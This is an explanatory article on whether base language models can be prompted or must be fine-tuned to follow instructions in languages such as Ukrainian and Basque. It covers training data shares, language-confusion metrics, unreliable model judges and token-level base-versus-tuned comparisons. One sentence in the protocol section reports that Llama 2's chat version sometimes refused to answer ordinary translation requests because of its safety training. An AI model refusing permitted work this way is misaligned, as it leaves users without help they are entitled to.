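# Getting base language models to follow instructions in languages other than English: prompting or fine-tuning

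## Base models, fine-tuning and the question of other languages

A base language model is a neural network trained only to continue text. Companies that build assistants such as ChatGPT train a base model further, on examples of requests and good answers, until it reliably does what a user asks. In both stages, most of the text is usually English. Anyone who wants a base model to follow instructions in Ukrainian, Basque or Chichewa (a language of Malawi and its neighbours) therefore has to decide whether to collect requests and answers in that language and train on them, or to rely on a well-chosen prompt without further training. Researchers disagree about this, partly because they have tested different things under the same name.

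### Predicting the next token

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for", after which "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" gets 0.33 and "of" gets almost nothing. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023 and that appears in much of the multilingual research, comes in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights.

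Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, because so much of the training text is English. Words in other languages are split into smaller parts. The German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and, in Jurafsky and Martin's example, 27 tokens. A model can therefore need more steps to write the same sentence in German, and a method that supplies the first one or two tokens of an answer may supply only part of a word.

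A model writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Two common ways to choose each token are greedy decoding and sampling. *Text Generation*, teaching material by Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), defines greedy decoding as always taking the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. The choice of method affects what a base model appears able to do. Suppose the Ukrainian token that would open a correct answer has a probability of 0.2 and some English token has 0.5. Greedy decoding will never start the answer in Ukrainian, while sampling will do so about one time in five.

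Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict tokens across a huge body of text. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of that text, which is a product over its tokens:

P(text) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

A base model predicts each token from the ones before it, up to some maximum length. Llama 2 was trained on two trillion tokens of text. Nobody labels the text, but predicting the end of "The square root of 4 is" takes a little arithmetic. *Prefix Text as a Yarn* (Zhan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) notes that if the text contains sentences with the same meaning in two languages, they may teach a model to translate.

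### Why a base model may not do as it is told

Web pages often contain questions followed by answers, so a base model given a question will often answer it. Instructions work less well. In an example from *Posttraining* (2026), a set of slides for the Berkeley course CS 288, the prompt asks for "The hippopotamus ate my homework" in Chinese, and the continuation is a second request, to translate "The giraffe ate my homework". This is a sensible guess about the document, since a page with one such request, perhaps an exercise sheet, probably has more.

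The slides then rewrite the task as a list of English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its Chinese version. After two finished lines, the likely completion of the hippopotamus line is its Chinese translation. The model and the task are the same, but the prompt now resembles a different kind of document. This is a teaching example, not a measurement. Researchers are mostly arguing about how far it generalises to other languages and to requests that don't fit any familiar kind of document.

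It can be hard to get a base model to answer an English instruction in another language, because English text is usually followed by more English text. Zhan and colleagues give a base model an English instruction to translate a sentence about diabetic mice into Ukrainian. The model continues in English and makes up another sentence for the person quoted.

### Training a model to follow instructions

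The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT: further training on pairs of an instruction x and a good response y. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but now training raises the probability of the response given the instruction:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, trained the chat version of the model by counting only errors on the response tokens, so it learned to write answers rather than users' questions. They stopped at 27,540 pairs because they found that a smaller set of careful examples worked better than millions of mixed ones from other sources. This set is tiny next to the two trillion tokens used in pretraining. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, say that SFT generally costs a small fraction of what the base model costs.

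Preference training often follows. Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, compared two responses and marked the better one, and the company gathered more than 1.4 million such comparisons. From these a second network, the reward model, learned to score responses. Its basic training loss for a prompt x, with chosen response y_c and rejected response y_r, was

−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

where r is the score and σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen response pulls ahead of the rejected one. Meta then trained the chat model towards responses that scored well. A comparison between a base model and a finished chat model like this one measures both kinds of training at once, and a gap between them cannot all be put down to SFT.

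Many of the multilingual experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains only two thin matrices, whose product it adds to a large weight matrix. *Getting More from Less* (2024), a study of multilingual fine-tuning, uses rank 8, at which a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 65,536 trained numbers instead of about 16.8 million. LoRA still counts as fine-tuning because it changes how the network computes. Elicitation, by contrast, gets a behaviour out of the model through its prompt or the way it picks tokens, without changing or adding any weights.

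### Why so much of the data is English

Touvron and colleagues ran a language identifier over Llama 2's pretraining text and found that 89.70% was English. Another 8.38% had no identifiable language, partly because it included program code. The next most common languages were German at 0.17% and French at 0.16%, while Ukrainian made up 0.07%. The list stops at 0.005% and does not include Hindi, Arabic or Basque. The developers warned that the model might not suit languages other than English.

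Few developers publish such figures, as *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (2023) pointed out, so outsiders have to estimate them for later models. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) had base models from 2024 and 2025 each write 100,000 passages without a prompt. They then identified the language of each passage, assuming that a model's unprompted output resembles its training text. They also identified the languages in a sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

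| Estimated share, % | English | Chinese | Russian | German | Spanish | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.3 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 | 74.9 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 6.2 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 73.4 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

For Llama 2, where the true shares are public, the estimates correlated with them at 0.77 and 0.80 for two model sizes. That correlation compares the order of the languages, so it supports the ranking better than the individual percentages. But the gap between 43% and 73% or more is wide enough that it would remain even if the estimates were quite inaccurate.

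So the web explains only part of the imbalance, and developers' choices explain the rest. Takase and Honda suggest that developers have little reason to add Japanese or Russian text if they want high scores on tests that do not depend on a particular culture, such as school mathematics. Those scores rise with the total amount of training, whatever the language, and some models do better on foreign-language problems when they reason in English.

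A small share of the training data can still be a lot of text. If German documents are about as long as the others, 0.17% of Llama 2's two trillion tokens is about 3.4 billion tokens, far more than anyone reads in a lifetime. Testing is needed to find out whether that is enough for the model to write good German.

Instruction data is even scarcer. Plain text is easy to collect in bulk, but instruction data needs matched requests and responses. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (Ponce and Etchegoyhen, 2025) notes that these cost much more to produce and remain concentrated in English. The Aya project recruited about 3,000 fluent volunteers, who wrote 204,000 pairs in 65 languages. That averages roughly 3,100 per language, but the distribution is uneven, with 14,597 pairs in Malagasy and 79 in Kurdish. Chichewa has 688, according to *BYOL* (2026), whose developers made up the shortfall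 with translations from English, French and other European languages.

Translation is the usual workaround, but licences limit it. Companies such as OpenAI and Google forbid customers to train competing models on their models' output, and a lot of published instruction data contains such output. In October 2026, Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-SFT*, still described SFT datasets as overwhelmingly English-centric. They examined 59 candidate datasets for a commercial collection and had to reject 45 over licensing or the origin of the text. They translated some of the remaining data and regenerated other parts with open models, which produced 502,818 pairs in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian, all already among the better-supplied languages.

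### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Instruction data is hard to get, but *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that it does rather little. Under the paper's superficial alignment hypothesis, a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment (here, training after pretraining) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can already write forum posts, exam papers and recipes, and fine-tuning picks out the helpful answer from among the kinds of text it knows.

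They reasoned that a rather small set of examples should therefore be enough. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts and responses, with no preference training. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than those of GPT-4, then the strongest model available, in 43% of comparisons. Others have since looked for more direct evidence. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, for example, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared base and tuned models token by token.

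*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that the hypothesis lacks precise definitions of "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats", and that its supporters rely on three different kinds of evidence: that a few examples are enough, that changing a few parameters is enough, and that a good prompt is enough. Any one of these could be true without the others. For example, fine-tuning on a thousand examples might achieve what no prompt can.

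The vagueness matters a good deal for other languages, because the hypothesis doesn't address whether the language of an answer is part of its format, like a numbered list or a polite opening. If the base model already writes decent Ukrainian, replying in Ukrainian is one of the things it can do, and getting it to do so should be easy. The same hypothesis implies that a small amount of fine-tuning won't make up for too little Ukrainian in pretraining. Zhan and colleagues extended the hypothesis to cross-lingual tasks and concluded that fine-tuning is "somewhat superficial" there too. Their evidence comes mainly from translation, which is not the same as following instructions in general.

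### Three tasks that go by one name

"Following instructions in another language" can describe at least three things.

In the first case, the user writes the request in the target language, which is the language they want the answer in. For example, a Basque speaker might ask for advice in Basque. Ponce and Etchegoyhen study this situation in French, Spanish and Basque. Because the prompt is in the target language, the model is more likely to continue in that language, but it still has to understand the request and write a useful answer.

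A different problem arises when the request is in English but the answer should be in another language, as when someone asks in English for a letter to a Ukrainian landlord. The English prompt makes an English answer more probable, but the model must switch to the other language from the first token of its answer.

Fixed tasks, such as translation or labelling each word of a sentence as a noun, verb and so on, differ from open-ended requests. When a model is asked in English to translate a sentence into Ukrainian, the source sentence determines what the answer should contain, and a researcher can score the output against a reference. The request for the landlord's letter looks similar, but the model has to produce the content itself. A good translation score shows that the model can produce Ukrainian when it has English content to work from, which is weaker evidence about open-ended requests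 than it may seem.

Some studies fit none of these, because they give the model a problem in another language and accept an answer in English. *Getting More from Less* mostly does this, on the grounds that writing in a language is a separate challenge from understanding problems posed in it. Scores from such tests are weak evidence of the quality of a reply in the target language.

The word "alignment" is also ambiguous. Jurafsky and Martin, like Zhou and colleagues, call a model aligned if its behaviour is helpful and avoids harm. A model can do one without the other, for example by following a Spanish request that it should have refused. In other multilingual research, "cross-lingual alignment" means that sentences with the same meaning in different languages produce similar patterns of numbers inside the network. *MEXA* (2024) uses alignment in this sense to estimate how well English-centred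 models handle other languages. Similar internal patterns may help a behaviour learned in English to appear in Ukrainian, but they are not the behaviour itself. Below, "alignment" refers to behaviour unless the internal sense is specified.

### Four possible answers

For a given base model, language and task, four positions are defensible, listed here roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

- Elicitation suffices. The base model can already do the task, and the right prompt brings it out: opening tokens for the answer, say, or a few worked examples. No weights change.
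- English-only SFT suffices. The model has to learn to follow instructions, but it can learn this from English pairs and then apply it elsewhere, an effect called cross-lingual transfer.
- Target-language SFT is needed. Behaviour learned from English carries over too weakly, and the training pairs must include the language itself, whether speakers write them or someone translates them.
- More target-language pretraining is needed. The model does not know the language well enough for any instruction data to help much. Developers then continue pretraining on plain text in that language, or start again with a different mixture, and usually do SFT afterwards.

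Between English-only and target-language SFT, a developer can mix a few other languages into the English data, which may also help languages outside the mixture. Whether English-only SFT is enough depends on how good the model needs to be. *IKS-Instruct* (2026), a dataset paper on Indian knowledge systems, summarises earlier work as showing that English instruction data transfers effectively to other languages but that native-language data gives better results. That could support English-only SFT for a developer who needs a usable model, or target-language SFT for one who needs the best model.

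The answer can also depend on the task and the language. Elicitation might be enough to get Llama 2 to translate into French, while open-ended conversation in Hindi, which makes up less than 0.005% of the model's pretraining text, might need more pretraining before other methods are worth trying.

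## Setting up the test: which base model, which failures, which measures

Before choosing between these four positions, a developer has to test how the base model responds in the target language with no help. How it fails is a clue to what it lacks. If it gives a sensible English answer to a Basque question, it has probably understood the question and may only need to be steered towards answering in Basque. If it replies in ungrammatical Basque, it probably needs more Basque text.

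### Is the base model really untuned?

Some developers train a base model on instruction data before they release it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI did so for a family of open models. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that a base model has learned only from ordinary text, as people do when they claim that a prompt alone brought out an ability.

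The Olmo 3 base model is pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then goes through "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of more selective text and a short stage on long documents. About 1.1% of the midtraining tokens come from Tülu 3, a dataset for SFT. That is still 1.45 million documents, about fifty times the number of pairs in Llama 2's SFT. Another 5.0% come from Flan, a collection of older language tasks written as instructions, and about 8.3% are thinking traces, in which a model reasons through a problem before answering it. The developers wanted to prepare the model for later fine-tuning, and they had already used the same part of Flan for Olmo 2.

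They also ran midtraining with and without the instruction data and thinking traces, using the same total number of tokens. The average score on their base-model benchmarks was 50.7 with them and 48.8 without. The largest gain was in mathematics, from 43.1 to 48.7. These benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics and code, so they are poor evidence about open-ended requests in other languages. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the instruction data from that of the thinking traces.

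A tester can't detect such material by checking whether the model recognises chat formatting. Ettinger and colleagues replaced the special markers that separate speakers in chat data with blank lines. When they left the markers in during a trial, the model kept printing them in its answers. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers.

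Suppose this base model answers a French request once a tester supplies the first word of the answer. The tester changed no weights, but the developers had already trained the model on about 16 million instruction documents. If those were mostly in English, the French answer might come from cross-lingual transfer, which would support English-only SFT rather than elicitation. The distinction needn't concern a developer who just wants a working French assistant, but it matters to anyone who cites the result in favour of the superficial alignment hypothesis or expects the same prompt to work on a different base model.

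Olmo 3 allows a fairly good control, because its developers released intermediate versions of the model as well as the final one. A tester can run the same prompts on the version from the end of pretraining, before midtraining. If the prompts work equally well there, the midtraining data was not responsible for their success. If they work less well, the cause remains uncertain, since midtraining also added mathematics, code and better web pages. Even the earlier version's training data may include some chatbot conversations that people had posted online.

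This check isn't possible for most models. The makers of leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, usually keep their training data private, and Qwen 3 32B has no public base version. If a prompt works on a model like that, a tester can claim only that it worked without *further* fine-tuning.

### Five kinds of failure

A model can fail to follow an instruction in quite different ways, and the remedies differ too.

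- It answers in the wrong language, usually English. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, give the example of a Japanese request for a short article on rowing exercise, which Llama 3 70B Instruct, a tuned model, answered with an article in English. The switch can also come partway through. Mixtral 8x7B began to explain the uses of oil in Chinese and carried on in German, and Command R, a model from the company Cohere, put the English word "would" into a Korean sentence.
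- It translates the request instead of answering it. The base version of Command R often did this with instructions in languages other than English. Given the Spanish for "How to escape from a helicopter stuck in water?", such a model might simply write the question out in English.
- It continues the prompt. This happened when Zhan and colleagues asked for a Ukrainian translation of the sentence about diabetic mice and got another English quotation. A base model may also answer properly and then make up the user's next question.
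- It never stops. Ponce and Etchegoyhen count an output as endless if it fills their limit of 2,048 tokens, which typically happens because the model is repeating itself. The output about the mice was heading that way, since its second line began the original sentence again.
- It writes unrelated computer code. A request for advice on a job interview might produce a Python function, for instance. Ponce and Etchegoyhen count any code that answers a request from outside the coding category of their test.

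Endless output and unrelated code are common enough to make some base models unusable without help. Given only an instruction, EuroLLM 9B, a model for European languages, failed in one of these two ways on 19.10% of French requests and 15.20% of Spanish ones. Smaller models failed often even in English, Llama 3.2 1B on 23.75% of requests and EuroLLM 1.7B on 37.00%, mostly by producing unrelated code. Ponce and Etchegoyhen applied a penalty for repeated tokens, which should have prevented some loops, so the rates might be higher without it.

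### Measuring the language of an answer

The most developed measure of the first failure is the Language Confusion Benchmark of Marchisio and colleagues. It has 2,600 "monolingual" prompts, written in the language the user wants the answer in, and 4,500 "cross-lingual" prompts, which ask in English for an answer in another language. It covers 15 languages, including German, Korean, Hindi and Vietnamese, but none with as little text available as Basque or Chichewa.

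The model writes at most 100 tokens for each prompt. A program splits the response into lines, and fastText, a small and fast language identifier, guesses the language of each line. A single line in the wrong language fails the whole response. If R is the set of all responses and E_L is the set with at least one such line, the line-level pass rate is

LPR = |R \ E_L| / |R|

where the bars count responses and the backslash means "leaving out".

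The word-level pass rate looks for stray words in the responses that passed the line test. If E_W is the set of responses with a stray word, it is

WPR = |(R \ E_L) \ E_W| / |R \ E_L|

The language confusion pass rate combines the two as a harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

LCPR = 2 · LPR · WPR / (LPR + WPR)

Marchisio and colleagues explain the need for a harmonic mean with a model that answers 100 Arabic prompts, one wholly in Arabic and 99 in English. Its LPR is 1%. The WPR covers only the Arabic response, which contains no English words, so it is 100%. An ordinary average would be 50.5%, which looks like moderate success. The harmonic mean is 2 · 0.01 · 1 / 1.01, or about 2%. Real models come close to this case. In Arabic, the tuned version of Llama 2 70B had an LPR of 0.3% and a WPR of 100%, for a combined score of 0.7%.

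The word test is much cruder than the line test. For six languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, such as Arabic and Korean, it searches for lower-case English dictionary words. For languages that do use the Latin alphabet, it searches only for characters from other alphabets, so it misses an English word in a German sentence or a French word in a Spanish one. Marchisio and colleagues chose these rules because ordinary language identifiers don't work on single words and language models weren't accurate enough either.

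A response can also pass both tests without answering the question. For example, a model that continues a Hindi question with more Hindi questions still writes every line in Hindi. The program also stops the model after 100 tokens, so it can't be used to distinguish a short answer from an endless one.

### What base and tuned models score

Marchisio and colleagues ran the monolingual prompts on the base and tuned versions of four models. The table shows the average percentage line-level pass rates, first for all 15 languages and then for Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese.

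| Model | Base, 15 languages | Tuned, 15 languages | Base, six languages | Tuned, six languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 97.5 | 48.3 | 98.5 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 46.0 | 94.7 | 12.1 |
| Command R | 86.3 | 98.6 | 85.9 | 99.6 |
| Command R+ | 82.1 | 99.2 | 78.4 | 99.2 |

The two Llama models got much worse at staying in the user's language after tuning, while the Command models got better. On Korean prompts, the base version of Llama 2 passed every time and the tuned version never did. Marchisio and colleagues blame mostly English tuning data, and their training experiments support this.

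A model can pass a Korean prompt just by continuing in Korean, so these results don't show that the base Llama models follow Korean instructions better. The cross-lingual prompts remove this advantage. On those, the base version of Command R passed only 1.1% of the time, against 68.1% for the tuned version. Labelling the request as a question and leaving a space for the answer raised the base model's rate to 20.9%. A base model's pass rate can therefore depend heavily on the language of the request and the layout of the prompt.

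The choice of tuned model matters just as much. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 99.0% on the monolingual prompts, while Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 46.0%. A prompting method might therefore seem far better than fine-tuning when compared with the older model, but no better when compared with the newer one. Llama 3.1 still had trouble with the cross-lingual prompts, passing 81.4% of the time overall but only 51.5% for Korean and 59.4% for Japanese.

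Later tests suggest that the problem has become rare in large tuned models but not in small base ones. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) tested large models from that year on a translation task and found stray Latin letters in 0.35% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4, 0.50% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.67% from GPT-5-Chat, 1.06% from DeepSeek-V3.1 and 5.07% from Qwen3-235B. These rates can't be compared with the pass rates above, because the test would mostly miss a response in the wrong language but the right script, such as Russian instead of Ukrainian.

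In *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025), the smallest Qwen 2.5 base model (0.5 billion parameters) had an average combined score of 65.27% on the monolingual prompts. Scores ranged from 94.27% in Russian to 2.02% in Hindi, which means that roughly one Hindi response in a hundred passed the line test. The question-and-answer layout that helped Command R raised the Vietnamese score from 37.96% to 58.63% but lowered the Arabic score from 92.68% to 59.56%. A developer therefore learns very little about the model from testing one layout in one language.

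### How often a plain request works

Another kind of baseline measures whether the model does the task at all. Zhan and colleagues gave the Llama 2 7B base model 500 sentences to translate in each of four directions, using ten prompts. These included a direct instruction, a polite question, and a request to "infill" the sentence in the target language. They counted any translation, however bad, as a success, using an automatic language identifier and then checking the results by hand.

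| Direction | Requests that produced a translation |
|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 21.6% |
| English to Chinese | 28.6% |
| German to French | 37.4% |
| Chinese to Portuguese | 39.6% |

The average is 31.8%. The model did better in the two directions that don't start from English, which fits the idea that an English sentence makes the model more likely to continue in English. Four directions are too few to confirm this, since the target languages also differ.

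Zhan and colleagues report a 31.8% success rate across ten prompt wordings. Their main text describes this as the share of prompts that succeeded, but their appendix makes clear that it is the share of requests, pooled over all ten wordings. They don't give a rate for each wording, so one might have worked most of the time and the others hardly ever. The rate for the best wording matters more than the average for judging whether elicitation can work. For their main experiments, they looked for a better prompt and settled on a layout with the source language, the sentence, and then the words "Ukrainian Translation:" or the equivalent. That prompt is a fairer baseline for any new method than the average of the ten.

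### Can language identifiers be trusted?

A language identifier is fairly reliable on a full sentence in a major language, but less so on short or informal text. Marchisio and colleagues used fastText only on lines of more than four words, and removed prompts that called for one-word answers, lists, code or equations. The same tool will be less accurate for a developer whose users want those things. The benchmark covers only standard languages, so a reply in a regional dialect might fail even though the user would welcome it.

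The language identifier may also confuse closely related languages. Nearly all the best models in the benchmark score slightly lower in Indonesian. GPT-4o, for example, passed on 94% of Indonesian prompts and at least 97.5% in each of the other languages. The models may really make more mistakes in Indonesian, but the identifier may also be mistaking some Indonesian responses for Malay, which is very similar. It could also confuse Ukrainian with Russian, or Spanish with Galician.

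The language identifier's error rate is higher per response than per line, because one rejected line fails the whole response. If the identifier wrongly rejects a proportion e of correct lines, and its errors are independent, a correct response of n lines passes with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% and ten lines, that is about 90%, so a perfect model would appear to fail about one time in ten. To account for this, testers can run the identifier on text written by native speakers and cut into lines of similar length. The pass rate on that text is the highest that a model could reasonably get.

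### Can model judges be trusted?

An identifier doesn't measure the quality of an answer, and human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a strong language model to score answers. This works fairly well in English. According to *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human ones more than 80% of the time in the study that introduced the method. That survey found only 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Many relied on a single judge, and the survey concludes that researchers tend to trust model judges too much.

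The evidence from smaller languages is discouraging. In *Judging Instruction Responses in a Low-Resource Language*, Ponce, Gete and colleagues (2026) had several models judge answers in Basque and compared their scores with those of human raters. The models' scores correlated fairly poorly with the human scores and with each other. The researchers also measured how closely the human raters agreed with each other, because human scores are a useful standard only if the raters are consistent.

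Model judges may be least reliable on the quality that matters most here, the correctness of the target language. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared model judges with native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. The rank correlation between them (1 for perfect agreement about the order, 0 for none) was 0.462 for grammar and 0.334 for coherence. For the correctness of the Bashkir itself it was 0.162, too low to distinguish from chance. The judges' average scores ranged only from 1.89 to 2.89, compared with 1.16 to 3.82 for native speakers, so good and bad models looked more alike than they should. On language, the judges ranked a GPT-2 model above YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B, while native speakers ranked them the other way round.

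Better judges for these languages are hard to build. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) tried several ways of making judges for English, Spanish and Basque, and describe the work as especially challenging for low-resource languages and for domains with little training data.

These doubts apply to some of the most relevant results. Ponce and Etchegoyhen used GPT-4 to score Latxa 3.1 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 with extra training in Basque. On bare Basque instructions, the base model scored 4.59 out of 5 for answering in the right language, and the tuned one scored 4.93. For overall quality, they scored 2.98 and 4.57. The 1.6-point quality gap is probably real, even with an unreliable judge, and it suggests that a model can write Basque without being much use to a Basque speaker. A difference of 0.1 between two prompting methods would be much less reliable. Ponce and Etchegoyhen also warn that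 judges sometimes give respectable scores to outputs that never end or turn into code, so they counted those outputs separately.

### A minimum protocol

A useful test needs at least four conditions, all with the same prompts and the same length limit:

- the base model with a bare instruction, in several wordings and layouts, with a separate result for each
- the base model with the elicitation method under test
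- a tuned version of the same base model
- the base model with the same requests in English, to show whether the trouble lies in the language or in following instructions at all

If possible, the tuned model should have had SFT on a known dataset and no preference training. Zhan and colleagues rejected Meta's chat version of Llama 2 because its safety training sometimes made it refuse to answer. Instead, they fine-tuned the base model on Alpaca, a public set of English instructions. A developer choosing a product should also include the best available tuned model in the test, since users could have that instead.

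Three controls are worth including. Testing a version of the model from before midtraining, if the developers have released one, shows whether early instruction data is responsible for the result. Using test material from after the model's release guards against the answers having been in its training data. Meta had not published the contents of Llama 2's training data, so Zhan and colleagues repeated their translation tests on a benchmark whose reference translations came out almost three months after the model. Running the language identifier on human text in the target language, as described above, shows how often it is wrong.

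No single measure detects all five failures:

| Failure | Effect on the line-level pass rate | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in English | Falls | Language identifier |
| Translates the request into English | Falls, as if the model had answered in English | Native speaker |
| Continues the prompt in the target language | None | Native speaker |
| Never stops | None, if the language is right | Share of outputs that reach the length limit |
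| Writes unrelated code | Unpredictable | Search for code, then check by hand |

The length limit should be well above 100 tokens, or a tester will mistake long answers for endless ones. The test also needs enough prompts to distinguish between methods. For a pass rate p measured on n prompts, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 prompts and a pass rate of 90%, that is 6 percentage points either way, which is larger than most differences between good methods. With 400 prompts, it falls to 3 points.

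To measure quality, at least two native speakers should rate the same sample of answers without knowing which method produced them, and the tester should publish how often the raters agree. A model judge can then score the remaining answers if it ranks the methods in the same order as the native speakers on the shared sample.

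## What fine-tuning changes in a base model

When a base model answers a Ukrainian request in English, it may be unable to produce a good Ukrainian answer, or such an answer may have been only slightly less probable than the English one. Elicitation can work only in the second case. To find out which case is more common, researchers run a base model and its tuned version on the same text and compare the probabilities they assign to the next token.

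### Comparing the models token by token

Lin and colleagues did this for English requests. They had the tuned model write a whole answer with greedy decoding, then went back through it one token at a time. At each position they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and looked up where the tuned model's next token came in the base model's ranking. This "base rank", η, puts every position in one of three groups:

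- Unshifted (η = 1): the two models have the same top token.
- Marginal (η = 2 or 3): the base model has a different top token, but might well produce this one when sampling.
- Shifted (η above 3): the base model is unlikely to produce the token.

With Llama 2 7B and its chat version, 77.7% of positions across 1,000 requests were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. The reported range of shifted positions for three pairs of models is slightly lower, at 5% to 7%. Two of the tuned models in those pairs, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B Instruct, had SFT but no preference training, so SFT alone also seems to cause few large shifts.

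The tokens that shift mostly affect the style of an answer. "Thank", "However", "Here" and "Remember" often shift, and so do "sorry" and "cannot", which tend to begin refusals. The facts usually stay the same. In an answer about a dog breed, the base model would also have chosen the name "Chihuahua" and most of the details about its weight and length. After the opening "Thank you for asking! The", it could write the rest of the answer fluently by itself.

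Shifts are also more common near the start of an answer. Soon after the fifth token, the tokens the tuned model chose had an average rank below 5 in the base model's predictions. The base model's probability for them kept rising, sometimes to nearly 1 by the end of the answer.

Some of this decline comes from the method. By the fiftieth position, the base model has been given 49 tokens of a good answer, and it was trained to continue text. It would probably do well there even if it could never have written the opening. The result is therefore good evidence that a base model can continue from a suitable start, but weaker evidence that it can follow instructions unaided.

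The percentages could also fail to reflect a switch of language. Suppose a tuned model writes a 100-token answer in Ukrainian where the base model would have begun in English. The first token is shifted, but after that the base model is continuing Ukrainian text and may predict the same tokens as the tuned model. Only 1% of positions would then count as shifted, even though the base model alone would have written the whole answer in the wrong language.

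### The same comparison in translation

Zhan and colleagues adapted the method to translation. They compared Llama 2 7B with a version they fine-tuned on Alpaca using LoRA. Since Alpaca is in English, the tuned model must have learned most of its Ukrainian during pretraining.

Both models read the same text, X. The tuned model's choice is its most probable next token:

y = argmax P(token | X; tuned model)

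The base model's K most probable tokens after the same text form a set, T_K. Agreement at K is the share of examples in which the tuned model's choice belongs to that set:

Agreement@K = (1/L) · Σ 1[y ∈ T_K]

Here L is the number of examples, and the bracket counts 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it isn't.

They measured agreement under two conditions. In the first, X was only the instruction, including the sentence to translate. In the second, X also included the first token of the tuned model's translation. For the sentence about diabetic mice, that token was "Ми", Ukrainian for "we".

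A made-up example with five sentences shows how the measure works. The table gives the base model's rank for the token the tuned model chose next.

| Sentence | Instruction only | Instruction and one token |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 1 |
| D | 35 | 3 |
| E | 400 | 14 |

With the instruction only, agreement is 20% at 1 (one sentence in five), 40% at 3 and 60% at 20. Sentences D and E still don't agree at 20. With one token added, the three figures are 60%, 80% and 100%.

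In the real experiment, the two models agreed much more once the base model had the extra token. Even where their top tokens differed, 90.8% of the tuned model's choices were among the base model's top 20. Zhan and colleagues call these tokens the "silent majority".

They also compared the full probability distributions, since agreement looks only at ranks. One of their measures was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Lin and colleagues had used as well. For distributions P and Q over the vocabulary it is

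KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) · log(P(w) / Q(w))

and it equals zero only if P and Q are identical. Suppose the tuned model gives 0.8 to a Ukrainian token and 0.2 to an English one, while the base model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With natural logarithms the divergence is 0.8 · log 8 + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. If a prefix moves the base model to 0.7 and 0.3, it drops to about 0.03.

Zhan and colleagues found that adding one token greatly reduced KL divergence, which they show in a chart without stating the values. Two related measures, Jensen–Shannon divergence and cross-entropy, also fell. Without the extra token, the base model often gave its own choice a high probability because it was continuing the instruction. More random sampling would probably not fix this.

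As Zhan and colleagues define it, the measure takes one token from each example, so the instruction-only condition tests the first token of the translation and the condition with a prefix tests the second. The second token may be easier to predict, because the first is often only the start of a word, which a model can complete without knowing what the sentence means. Some of the rise in agreement may therefore come from this difference in difficulty rather than from the prefix. Zhan and colleagues also tested only models with about 7 billion parameters.

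### What a place in the top 20 is worth

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the top 20 make up about 0.06% of it. A figure of 90.8% is far above chance, and means that the base model usually ranked the right token among its top 20.

The token that a base model ranks twentieth has a probability of at most 5%, because twenty tokens, including that one, are at least as probable and all the probabilities add up to 1. In general, the token at rank r has a probability of at most 1/r. Greedy decoding takes only the token at rank 1, so a token's place in the top twenty doesn't mean that the base model would have written it.

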